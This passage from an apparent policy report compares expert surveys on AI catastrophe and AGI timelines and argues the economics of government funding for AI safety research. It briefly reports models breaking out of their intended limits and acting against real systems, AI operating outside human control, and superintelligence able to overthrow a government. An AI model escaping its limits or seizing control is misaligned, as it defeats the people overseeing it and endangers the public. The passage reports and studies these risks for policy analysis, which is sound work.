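LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, covered AI capability. The panel forecast whether, before 2100, most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

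The median expert put the chance of AGI at 80 per cent. If AGI arrives, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Multiplying these probabilities by 80 per cent gives an overall chance of AGI of 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the overall median is in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also put the chance of AGI at 80 per cent, but their median date if AGI arrives was slightly earlier, at 2047.

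These dates and the wave 9 results suggest that the experts expect serious harm well before AGI. They gave a 31 per cent chance to a major harmful event by 2035, but only a 20 per cent chance to AGI by 2039. A government that timed its safety spending to the AGI date would therefore be late in addressing the kinds of harm that LEAP's experts think most likely.

For the near term, the institute used a measure from METR, which tests how long a software task AI can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. The median expert expected AI to succeed at 80 per cent of eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Both groups expected the record task length to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, up from one and a half hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos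 model.

Experts disagree widely, which the medians don't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from the range of outcomes that each expert thought possible.

### People who lead AI safety work

In February 2026, people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the study of extinction risks and AI safety, answered a survey about risk and timelines, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Most respondents had chosen their careers because they take these dangers seriously, so high estimates are unsurprising.

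The respondents' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, and the mean was 34 per cent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 per cent, and the full range was 5 to 95 per cent. Nine people gave 70 per cent or more.

Disempowerment is vaguer than death, and the respondents understood it in different ways. One put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might still leave a future worth having. Another would not count it as disempowerment if AI systems ran everything but human preferences still shaped the result. The 25 per cent therefore can't be compared directly with LEAP's 10 per cent for mass death by 2100 in the rapid world.

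The same people gave a median date of 2033 for AGI, with the middle half of answers between 2031 and 2036. AGI here meant a system that could do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers had adopted it. Those jobs include physical work, and some respondents would have given earlier dates for office jobs alone. LEAP's definition excludes physical work, but the system must excel in every remaining occupation and be on the market. The first difference makes LEAP's definition easier to meet and the others make it harder, so together they are unlikely to explain a gap of more than twenty years between the two groups' medians.

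Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). The expected AGI date accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in risk estimates.

The dates were more clearly linked to how respondents would use the field's resources. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, while those who expected it later leaned towards putting in less. Asked to choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15 per cent of respondents chose technical safety research. More chose advocacy and policy work. Even among leaders of the field that would receive the money, concern about AI does not necessarily lead to support for more research grants.

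### National security practitioners

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed people closer to those who would advise a government on such threats. *AI and the Future of National Security* reports responses from 111 American national security practitioners, collected between 30 April and 15 July 2026. About 87 per cent had worked for the US government, half of them for at least ten years. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, invited 350 people through its professional networks, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The sample does not represent the whole national security community and may lean towards people who already consider AI important.

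The median respondent expected "AGI-like" systems, with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, in 2032. Four in five expected them by 2035. The median date for systems that significantly surpass humans in all domains was 2038, though twenty respondents thought such systems would never arrive. Respondents split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI.

Respondents gave a median chance of 33 per cent that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent, so the median describes few respondents well. Part of the spread may arise because the event, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise it, has no minimum severity. A model that briefly escapes a test environment and a system that nobody can switch off could both qualify. Shortly after the survey closed, companies and AISI disclosed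 several incidents in which models had broken out of their intended limits and acted against real systems, so on the loosest reading the event had already happened.

Estimates for mass death were much lower. The survey asked for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Twenty-six per cent of respondents put it at 10 per cent or higher, but most put it lower, typically between 1 and 5 per cent. That typical answer is close to LEAP's 1 to 5 per cent by 2050, although LEAP's event would kill about 80 times as many people. A majority of respondents put the chance of extinction from AI within 50 years below 1 per cent.

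Respondents also said how much risk of catastrophe society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Thirty-five per cent would accept less than 1 per cent, 12 per cent would accept 20 per cent or more, and 24 per cent were too unsure to name a limit. Fifty-six people, only half the sample, gave usable answers to both this question and the one about 10 million deaths. Of these, 45 per cent thought the actual risk was above their own limit, and another 16 per cent placed it in the same band as their limit. This comparison is useful for setting a budget because it shows whether people think the present risk is too high, as well as how large they think it is.

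### AI researchers in 2023

The best-known older survey, conducted in autumn 2023, collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, many of whom did not work on safety. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused one of the questions, 1,321 of the researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. The mean was more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. This gap shows why the Delphi study's means are not directly comparable with LEAP's medians.

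The question did not specify a time frame, so a researcher who answered 5 per cent might have been thinking of the next twenty years or the next thousand.

The 2023 survey did ask when AI would reach certain capabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the survey's estimate of a 50 per cent chance by 2047 of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A similar survey in 2022 gave a date of 2060, so the estimate moved 13 years closer in one year. The 2023 survey predates the systems of the past three years, so it is now mainly a historical baseline.

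### Dates for harm and totals

Of these surveys, only LEAP's ninth wave gives dates for harm, in detail for the smaller event and at three points in time for the death of a tenth of humanity. The Delphi study gives a single total for five years, so it doesn't show whether the experts expected the harm in 2026 or 2030. The safety leaders, the national security practitioners and the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave dates for capability but only totals for harm.

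A probability that covers a long period is of limited use to someone who has to set a budget now. The safety leaders' estimate of 25 per cent by 2100 could mean that nearly all of the risk comes in the 2030s, soon after they expect AGI. It could also mean that the risk is spread evenly over the rest of the century, with less than two percentage points in the next five years.

In the table, "dates" means that the survey shows how the probability builds up over time, or gives a median year. Estimates are medians unless the table states otherwise.

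| Who answered | Event | Horizon | Estimate | Dates or total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | | | | |
| Delphi experts, Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, with no new safeguards | 2025 to 2030 | Mean 21.5% | Total |
| LEAP experts, Forecasting Research Institute | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | 62% | Dates: about 16% by 2031, 31% by 2035 |
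| LEAP superforecasters | The same | End of 2050 | 70% | Dates: about 18% by 2031, 35% by 2035 |
| LEAP experts | Death of over 10% of humanity, slow progress | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.08%, 1%, 2% | Dates |
| LEAP experts | Death of over 10% of humanity, rapid progress | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 1%, 5%, 10% | Dates |
| US security practitioners, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | AI operates outside human control | Ten years | 33% | Total |
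| US security practitioners | More than 10 million deaths | Before 2050 | 26% of respondents gave 10% or more | Total |
| AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | 25% | Total |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 5% | Total |
| **Capability** | | | | |
| LEAP experts, Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms top professionals in non-physical work | Before 2100 | 80% | Dates: 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |
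| AI safety leaders | AI could do over 90% of jobs | None | 2033 | Dates |
| US security practitioners | Human-level AI in all domains | None | 2032 | Dates |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | None | 2047 | Dates |

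## How far can these estimates be trusted?

Different groups of experts broadly agree that AI will probably cause a serious accident or attack by 2050, but their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe can differ more than a hundredfold. Nobody has yet been able to check a long-range forecast of harm, but most of the many forecasts of AI capabilities that people have checked predicted slower progress than occurred.

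### What counts as a catastrophe

The Delphi study defined harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Losses on that scale are far more common than deaths on that scale. Hurricane Harvey killed about 100 people in 2017, but it would meet the study's definition because it did about $125 billion of damage in the United States.

No single cyberattack has come close to either. By most accounts the most costly was NotPetya, malware that Russia released in 2017, and the White House put its cost at about $10 billion. But the experts were rating harm over five years, and ordinary losses, such as those from online crime, add up. One panellist, writing about discrimination by AI systems, doubted that modest safeguards could keep its cost below $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over the five years. On that view, biased hiring and lending software could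 count as a catastrophe, as an engineered pandemic could.

Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial with six experts because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. They also concede that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equally severe, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

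One figure can therefore stand for very different beliefs. In this invented example, two experts give the same answer:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $100 billion loss with few deaths | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of a million deaths | 1% | 20% |
| Points on "catastrophic" | 21 | 21 |
| Expected damage, at $10 million a life | $120 billion | $2,000 billion |

Expert B expects nearly 17 times as much damage as Expert A, and would presumably want a very different budget.

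The Delphi researchers needed a common scale to compare 24 risks, from loss of privacy to weapons. The comparison is still weak near the top of the list. The five risks with the highest average severity scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, which is too close for a government to judge which of them deserves more money.

Another panellist raised a problem that better thresholds would not solve. Some formulas for estimating kidney function work less well for certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. The panellist asked whether to count all those deaths, or only the number beyond what would occur if doctors used the next best method. Setting a budget for prevention requires the second number, and the study doesn't show which one each expert had in mind.

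### Who answers, and what they are asked

Some of the Delphi panellists, like the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, may have chosen their work because AI risk worries them. Of the 826 invitations that Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 (20 per cent) led to a completed survey. The other 109 panellists came through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form. Each panellist rated only the risks in their own field, where they may be more worried than other experts.

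Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and the less worried superforecasters in the 2022 tournament spent four months exchanging arguments, with incentives to share their best ones, but neither group moved the other much. This could mean that the specialists knew something the generalists could not absorb in four months, or that pessimists are more likely to become specialists, and the tournament can't distinguish between these explanations.

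The 2023 survey of AI researchers has attracted the most criticism, much of it in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. He objected that they came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some told respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. Readers who forget that assumption can overestimate the risk. For example, a researcher who thinks such machines would pose a 10 per cent risk, but sees only a 50 per cent chance that anyone ever builds them, puts the overall risk at 5 per cent. The objection to that assumption applies less to the survey's well-known median of 5 per cent, which came from a question about future AI advances in general.

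Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey by the research group AI Impacts and regretted it, because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers think the risk is real, and that at least one survey should ask them.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, objects to who funded the work. AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a possible cause of extinction. Lashkari quotes Weiss-Blatt calling the work a "well-funded panic campaign" in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a set of slides for an economics conference. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* adds that the FTX Future Fund, the charity of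 a cryptocurrency exchange, pledged up to $250,000 for the 2022 edition and went bankrupt before paying. Grace said that opinions inside AI Impacts vary more than outsiders think, and pointed to Grace's own essay setting out the case against expecting extinction.

The funding is a reason to read the questions closely, but it doesn't show that the answers are wrong. It also can't explain the high figures in the Delphi study, because the Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for that study.

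Non-response is a more serious problem. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers and 2,778 replied, or 14 per cent. Half of those who answered the extinction question gave 5 per cent or more. If all the non-respondents would have given less than that, the share of invited researchers giving 5 per cent or more would be 7 per cent. If they would all have given at least 5 per cent, it would be 93 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't rule them out. Dietterich's refusal suggests that some sceptics chose not to take part. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, ignored the invitation because she had too much email. Grace's team had tried to improve coverage by writing to more people and adding conferences, but Mitchell pointed out that the survey still left out the leading AI ethics conferences.

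The wording of a question can change the answer by decades. The same researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task and 2116 for machines that could do every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Anyone who quotes only one of them is in effect choosing between two very different timelines.

Researchers can also seem less concerned when they are asked a different question. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, behind malicious use at 11 per cent and misinformation at 9 per cent. This is consistent with the 5 per cent median, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about fraud, which is happening now.

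Even careful organisations can misreport a question. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first LEAP report after a critic complained about how it had described one, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. The question had asked panellists to predict the panel's own later verdict on AI progress, which is slightly different from predicting the progress itself. LEAP's AGI forecast also depends on whether most panellists will agree that AGI exists, so it should be interpreted with the same care.

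### When experts differ a hundredfold

Suppose five experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.5, 1, 2, 10 and 50 per cent. The median, or middle answer, is 2 per cent, and the mean is 12.7 per cent. If the last expert changes 50 to 90, the mean rises to 20.7 per cent and the median stays at 2. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is $127 billion using the original mean and $20 billion using the median.

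Someone who thinks each of the five answers is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because a one in five chance that the risk is 50 per cent adds ten percentage points to the estimate. Someone who suspects that the highest answer reflects carelessness or a misread question should prefer the median, which doesn't depend on how extreme the outer answers are. Lashkari lists several biases that could distort such answers, including probability compression, in which people pull very small and very large chances towards the middle. For example, an expert who believes the risk is one in ten thousand may type "1 per cent" because it feels small, overstating the risk a hundredfold.

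Median estimates for a set of outcomes also may not add up to 100 per cent, even when each person's estimates do. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* describes an earlier survey in which 559 researchers divided 100 per cent among five possible results of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad" was 5 per cent and the mean was 14. The five means add up to 99 per cent because of rounding, but the five medians add up to only 60, so a planner who used the median for every outcome would leave 40 per cent of the probability unassigned.

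Both kinds of average hide the disagreement. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The average of the two is about 10 per cent, which is not close to either group's median.

The same project suggests that part of the dispute is about timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance of AI doing severe harm to humanity within a thousand years, compared with 40 per cent in the worried group. Severe harm included a large fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction, and this broader definition also narrowed the gap between the groups. Still, many of the sceptics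 evidently thought the danger was real but far in the future.

### Whether past forecasts came true

Most past forecasts of AI ability predicted slower progress than occurred. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants and 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions whose answers are now known. They include four on AI progress. Three were about benchmarks for competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and understanding of long texts (QuALITY), and the fourth was about winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

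| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A forecast that gave a low probability to something that later happened is not necessarily mistaken. Four such forecasts look more like a mistake, but general progress in language models drove all four outcomes, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones.

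The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable power to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So they did not consistently underestimate technological progress. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

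Other forecasting contests had similar results. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but superforecasters had not. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of later forecasts and also found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while experts did somewhat better. Heads of AI companies expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Someone who expected what they promised in six months to take six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

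The famous scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was clearly too fast. It has AI advancing from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75 per cent in July 2026. They were assessing their own forecast, as Todd partly was, but all three reported their own errors.

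AI has already reached one milestone sooner than LEAP's forecast suggested. Murphy and colleagues reported that in 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2040. Spread evenly, that is about four percentage points a year. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that an AI system solved one in about October 2026, after 88 hours of work.

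There is little evidence for correcting the harm forecasts in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their views on long-run risk, so neither the pessimists nor the sceptics have a clearly better record. Harm also depends on laws, wars and elections, which are harder to predict than test scores. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) looks back at a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, predicted how the years to 2026 would go. Most of the essay's technical predictions held up, but most of its political ones did not.

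Nobody has scored a long-term forecast of severe harm, because none of the forecast periods has ended. The next batch of tournament questions comes due in 2030, when the Delphi study's five-year period also ends.

### How quickly the answers age

The Delphi experts finished answering in November 2025, and LEAP's ninth wave closed in June 2026. Both are recent for social science, but AI has moved quickly since. LEAP's eighth wave repeated questions from summer 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that within nine months experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact. Policy has changed too. The main Delphi figures assumed no new safeguards, and governments have since announced some. Two days after the ninth wave closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute says this did not count towards its question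 about governments blocking a release, because the models had already been released.

Individual forecasters have changed their estimates much more. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason was that AI had gone from struggling with school mathematics competitions to solving famous open problems in about two years. Patel argues that AI research is similar to mathematics because it rewards patient work on well-defined problems. An outside assessment by METR supports part of this. It found that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast on such problems as a year earlier, probably in large part because it used AI to do the work.

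Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, looks at the same progress and expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20 per cent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. An intelligence explosion here means that AI improves itself until it surpasses every human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

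Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about whether better software alone would keep AI progress accelerating if AI systems took over AI research but the supply of chips stayed fixed. Kokotajlo expects that it would, because each generation of AI would use the chips much better than the last. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that the acceleration would last long. More mathematical proofs will not settle this, which may be why people who have seen the same results still disagree.

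Others expect it even sooner. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, who once led AI safety at the US government's institute, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows development. These are the views of a few well-known people, and podcasts have some reason to invite guests with striking opinions. They also mostly predict capabilities, so they can't simply replace the surveys' figures for harm. But even Erdil, the most cautious of them, sees a one in five chance of something that would transform the world within about two years.

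### What a budget officer can take from the surveys

The estimates for smaller disasters are the most reliable. LEAP's experts and superforecasters have different training and have disagreed sharply about AI in the past, yet they put the chance of at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62 and 70 per cent respectively. The public's estimate is lower, at 35 per cent, but still high enough to cause concern. A finance ministry can reasonably treat such an event as an ordinary planning risk, with a roughly one in six chance of happening by the end of 2031.

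When estimating the risk that a tenth of humanity dies, a range is safer than a single figure. LEAP's medians run from 1 to 5 per cent by 2050, depending on how fast AI improves, and superforecasters in 2022 gave 0.73 per cent. An official can work out a programme's value at both ends of this range. If the programme is worth funding at 0.73 per cent, the experts' disagreement doesn't affect that decision. The range for extinction is so wide that ministers have to decide whose judgement to rely on, and using an average would hide that choice.

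The Delphi study's 21.5 per cent is not the chance of a million deaths, and the ten-point fall in that figure under "pragmatic mitigations" does not show how much a safety budget would reduce risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work, and they point out that high risks may have fallen further simply because they had further to fall.

A government could get better estimates at little cost by funding a yearly survey with separate questions about deaths and financial losses, each tied to a specific date. The same questions should go to AI specialists and to people with a record of accurate forecasts. LEAP already has a suitable panel for this survey.

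## Why should governments pay, rather than AI companies and donors?

Companies already pay for research that makes their products reliable because they have good commercial reasons to do so. They have much less reason to pay for research that mainly protects other people from rare, very large disasters, and the case for public funding rests mostly on this kind of research. Governments face a similar problem, since each can wait for another country to pay.

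### Why a company pays too little

Suppose a research project costs $100 million and would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. It would avert $1 billion of expected harm, ten times its cost. Suppose also that the AI developer would bear only 5 per cent of the damage, through lost customers, repairs and compensation. The project would then be worth $50 million to the developer, which would lose $50 million by paying for it, even though society as a whole would gain $900 million. The developer would break even only if it bore a tenth of the damage.

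The 5 per cent figure is hypothetical, but the problem is real. Bengio and colleagues point out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. The victim of a fake pornographic image, for example, may never have used the product that made it. They add that companies have even less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

Rivals can also use the results of a company's safety research. Suppose a project would prevent $1 billion in damage, and five AI companies would each bear 5 per cent of that damage because a disaster at any of them would turn customers against the whole industry. Together they would save $250 million, so a joint project costing less than that would pay for itself, but each company would do better still if the other four paid. Companies appear to respond to this incentive in research generally. *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment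 in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) examined 800,000 publications by American companies and the patents that cited them. Companies did more research when they used it in their own inventions, and less when rivals used it.

Competition adds another cost. If the project delays a new model and rivals take $30 million of profit in the meantime, the developer's cost rises to $130 million. Society loses much less from the delay, because customers still get a product and the profit goes to another company.

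Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that these pressures mainly affect exploratory research. Companies have spent heavily on refining known methods, such as training on human preferences, but have less reason to look for new ways to build safe systems. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which 70 per cent wanted safety research to be given higher priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the examples of safety research included biased AI. Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. The survey is suggestive, but it measures what researchers want rather than what companies spend.

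### Countries can wait for each other too

If the harm fell on countries in proportion to their economic output, the United States would bear about a quarter of it and Britain about 3 per cent. The same $100 million project would then save the United States $250 million and Britain $30 million, so the United States should pay for it even if nobody else helps. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for states in that position. Britain should wait for the Americans, because it would save less than the project costs.

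Governments sometimes fund research even when they could free ride on others' spending. Britain accounts for most of the identifiable public money for AI safety research. Its ministers may expect larger benefits from the research. If Britain receives 3 per cent of the worldwide benefit, its share alone would cover the project's cost if the research averts at least $3.3 billion of harm worldwide. They may also care about harm to foreigners, or want influence over the technology.

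Free riding matters more for some kinds of work than for others. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish goods that need a single breakthrough from goods that need contributions from many countries. One country could pay for a new way to prove that a system is safe, which everyone could then use, but common testing standards need broad participation. In other cases the least careful country determines everyone's risk, so a British discovery does little good if a laboratory elsewhere ignores it.

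The temptation to race is harder to resist. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, models two identical countries. Each chooses either a careful pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the careful country wins with probability *x*, which is below a half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents catastrophic risks such as misuse or loss of control.

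A country that accelerates against a careful rival has an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and a loss of *c*. If the gain exceeds *c*, both countries accelerate even though both would be better off if neither did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* exceeds the gain, neither country has a reason to accelerate while the other is careful. But if one accelerates, the other bears *c* anyway, so it always does better to accelerate too. The table uses invented values of *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.25, so the gain from accelerating is 20.

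| Cost *c* | Each, if both are careful | The only one to accelerate | The only careful one | Each, if both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 30 |

This means safety research can sometimes leave the countries worse off. Suppose research lowers *c* from 30 to 10. If the countries were already racing, each gains 20. If they were holding back because racing was too dangerous, they now start to race, and each ends up with 50 instead of 60. A government that funds safety research therefore also has reason to seek an agreement on the pace of AI development.

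Dates matter here as well. In another version of the model, the countries earn something in every round until one of them builds AGI. Let *p* be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, *C* what a country earns per round when both are careful, and *F* what it earns by accelerating alone. If each country picks one pace and keeps to it, both stay careful when

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

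With the payoffs in the first row of the table and a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, a country has to gain at least 1.1 more per round from being careful than from accelerating. With a 50 per cent chance, it has to gain 10 more. So cooperation is harder when countries expect AGI soon. The threat of retaliation can help, but only if each country can detect when the other accelerates, which is an argument for funding research on verification.

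Abraham and colleagues list many simplifications in their model, including that the countries face the same payoffs, agree about the risks and know that one of them will build AGI. But the American and Chinese governments may well disagree about *c*.

### Why companies and donors might be enough

A chatbot that invents a refund policy costs its owner money. Trout expects competition to lead companies to do a lot of research on such errors, because they are frequent, customers notice them, and a company that eliminated them would have a large advantage.

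*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) formally models companies' incentives to invest in safety. One company provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Accidents cost the agencies money, and both they and the provider can pay for extra safety training. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But the provider may invest too little, even in preventing everyday errors, because the fees it negotiates give it only part of the benefit. The analysis excludes catastrophic risks, so it isn't evidence that the market will deal with them.

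Customers also penalize companies only for faults they can see. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) warns that untrustworthy models drive customers away, but that companies in a hurry can neglect protection against serious risks. It notes that NIST has ranked facial recognition algorithms by accuracy since 2017, which lets buyers compare them. Such public testing is fairly cheap and gives companies a commercial reason to improve.

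Donors are faster than governments because a foundation can approve a grant without waiting for a legislature. They can also fund unusual ideas that a public committee would reject. But their budgets depend on the wealth and opinions of a few people, and can disappear, as the FTX Future Fund's did. Donors have no special claim on the benefits of the research, so how much they give depends on what they can afford and what they care about, and there is no reason to expect that amount to match the size of the risk.

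### Does public money replace private money?

If a government spends $100 million on safety research and companies respond by cutting their own by $30 million, the field gains only $70 million. Companies might cut back because the grants pay for work they would have done anyway. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) also raises the possibility that public research makes it easier for competitors to enter the market, which lowers the return on a company's own research.

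Azoulay and colleagues tested how public research funding affects company patenting in American medicine. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) rank grant applications and fund them in order until the money runs out. By chance, some research areas have more of their borderline applications just above the cut-off, and so receive a windfall. The researchers compared areas with larger and smaller windfalls to separate the effect of the money from the promise of the field. An extra $10 million led to 2.7 more company patents, after allowing for any private research that it displaced. About half of the patents from NIH funding concerned a different disease from the one the grant was for. NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), a summary of an earlier draft, adds that company patenting did not fall in areas without NIH grants, so companies had apparently not just moved their researchers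 to the funded areas.

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) found the same pattern more widely, using data on industries in rich countries and on French companies. It estimated that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research raised privately funded research by 5 to 6 per cent. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries. That effect would be welcome in AI safety, though a finance ministry may see it as a benefit lost abroad.

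*The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) is less encouraging. It separates three things that universities produce. The figures show how companies' own output changed when the relevant university output rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation.

| More of this from universities | Company patents | Company publications |
|---|---|---|
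| PhD graduates | About +53% | About +22% |
| Patents | About −51% | About −33% |
| Scientific publications | Little effect | Little effect |

University patents may displace company research because start-ups use them to compete with established firms. Arora and colleagues warn against generalising from medicine, where public knowledge did encourage private research. *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, the version of their paper since accepted by a journal, still finds that companies respond little to publications directly on average, but finds a stronger positive response in the life sciences and among companies near the technological frontier.

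Frontier AI companies fit that last description, which is mildly reassuring. The comparison with medicine is weaker, because a drug company can patent and sell what it builds on an NIH discovery, while a company that learns to detect deception in its models may have nothing new to sell. Public funding may well attract private funding when safety research improves a product, though companies already had a reason to pay for that work. If the research mainly protects people outside the company, there is little private funding to displace and little reason to expect public funding to attract more.

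The PhD result should also be read with caution. A graduate who studied interpretability at public expense may take a job making models more capable, and this would count as a success if success is measured by company patents.

A project as good as the one in the example would still be worth funding unless the public money displaced a very large amount of company spending. If benefits are proportional to the research done, the benefits of a $100 million public grant cover its cost unless companies cut their own spending by more than $90 million. If a project's benefits are only slightly above its cost, even a small cut could make the grant not worth funding. Companies don't disclose their safety budgets, so a government could not currently tell how much they had cut.

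### Making the company pay

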